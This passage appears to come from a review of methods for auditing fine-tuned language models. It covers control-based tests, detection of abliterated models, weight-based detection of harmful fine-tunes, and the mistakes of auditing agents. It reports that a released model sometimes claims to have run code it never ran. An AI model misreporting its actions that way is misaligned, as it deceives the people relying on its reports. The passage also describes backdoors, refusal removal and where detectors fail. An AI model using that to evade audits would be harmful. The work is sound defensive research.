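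The test also works when the controls are other behaviours rather than other models. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an ordinary released model, sometimes claims to have run code that it never ran. At p = 5%, R was 0.64 for this behaviour. It was zero for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an earlier large prompt search had failed to find in the model. Kane and colleagues haven't compared their test with other methods in a realistic audit. The test also needs a specific suspicion, so auditors can only use it after a method that supplies one, such as Diff Mining or Diff Interpretation Tuning.

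Even a confirmed difference can have an innocent cause. Hurtado's E₁ is high for any change that lies mostly in one direction, and by itself it can't distinguish an edit that removes refusals from one that strengthens them. Hurtado adds a second signal, the gap between the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests as a fraction of the same gap in the base. Together they separated 57 abliterated models from 37 harmless edits with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.90 for E₁ alone. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen abliterated model scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing.)

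Harmful fine-tunes that don't target refusals so directly are harder to classify. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) used the singular-vector representation from WeightWatch to distinguish harmful from harmless fine-tunes, with an AUROC between 0.57 and 0.66 in four test settings. The test may underrate the method, because it used adapters on the query and value matrices, whereas WeightWatch normally examines the matrices that write to the residual stream. Even so, a large or concentrated weight change isn't enough to show that a fine-tune is harmful.

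Automated auditors also misinterpret what they find. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), an agent gave high risk scores to models trained on ProteinLMBench, a dataset about proteins, because it mistook the material for medical misinformation. It also rated a backdoored dataset as especially risky, probably because its own training data discussed sleeper agents. Subliminal learning, where the data looks harmless, was the hardest attack for it to detect.

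An auditor who can't train a control model to rule out innocent explanations can use other fine-tunes made for the same purpose as a rough substitute. For example, if a shop's assistant recommends the shop's own products more often than the base model does, other shops' assistants will probably do the same for theirs. A preference for a supplier that the shop never mentions would be harder to explain, and the auditor could ask the developer about it, using the counts from both models as evidence.
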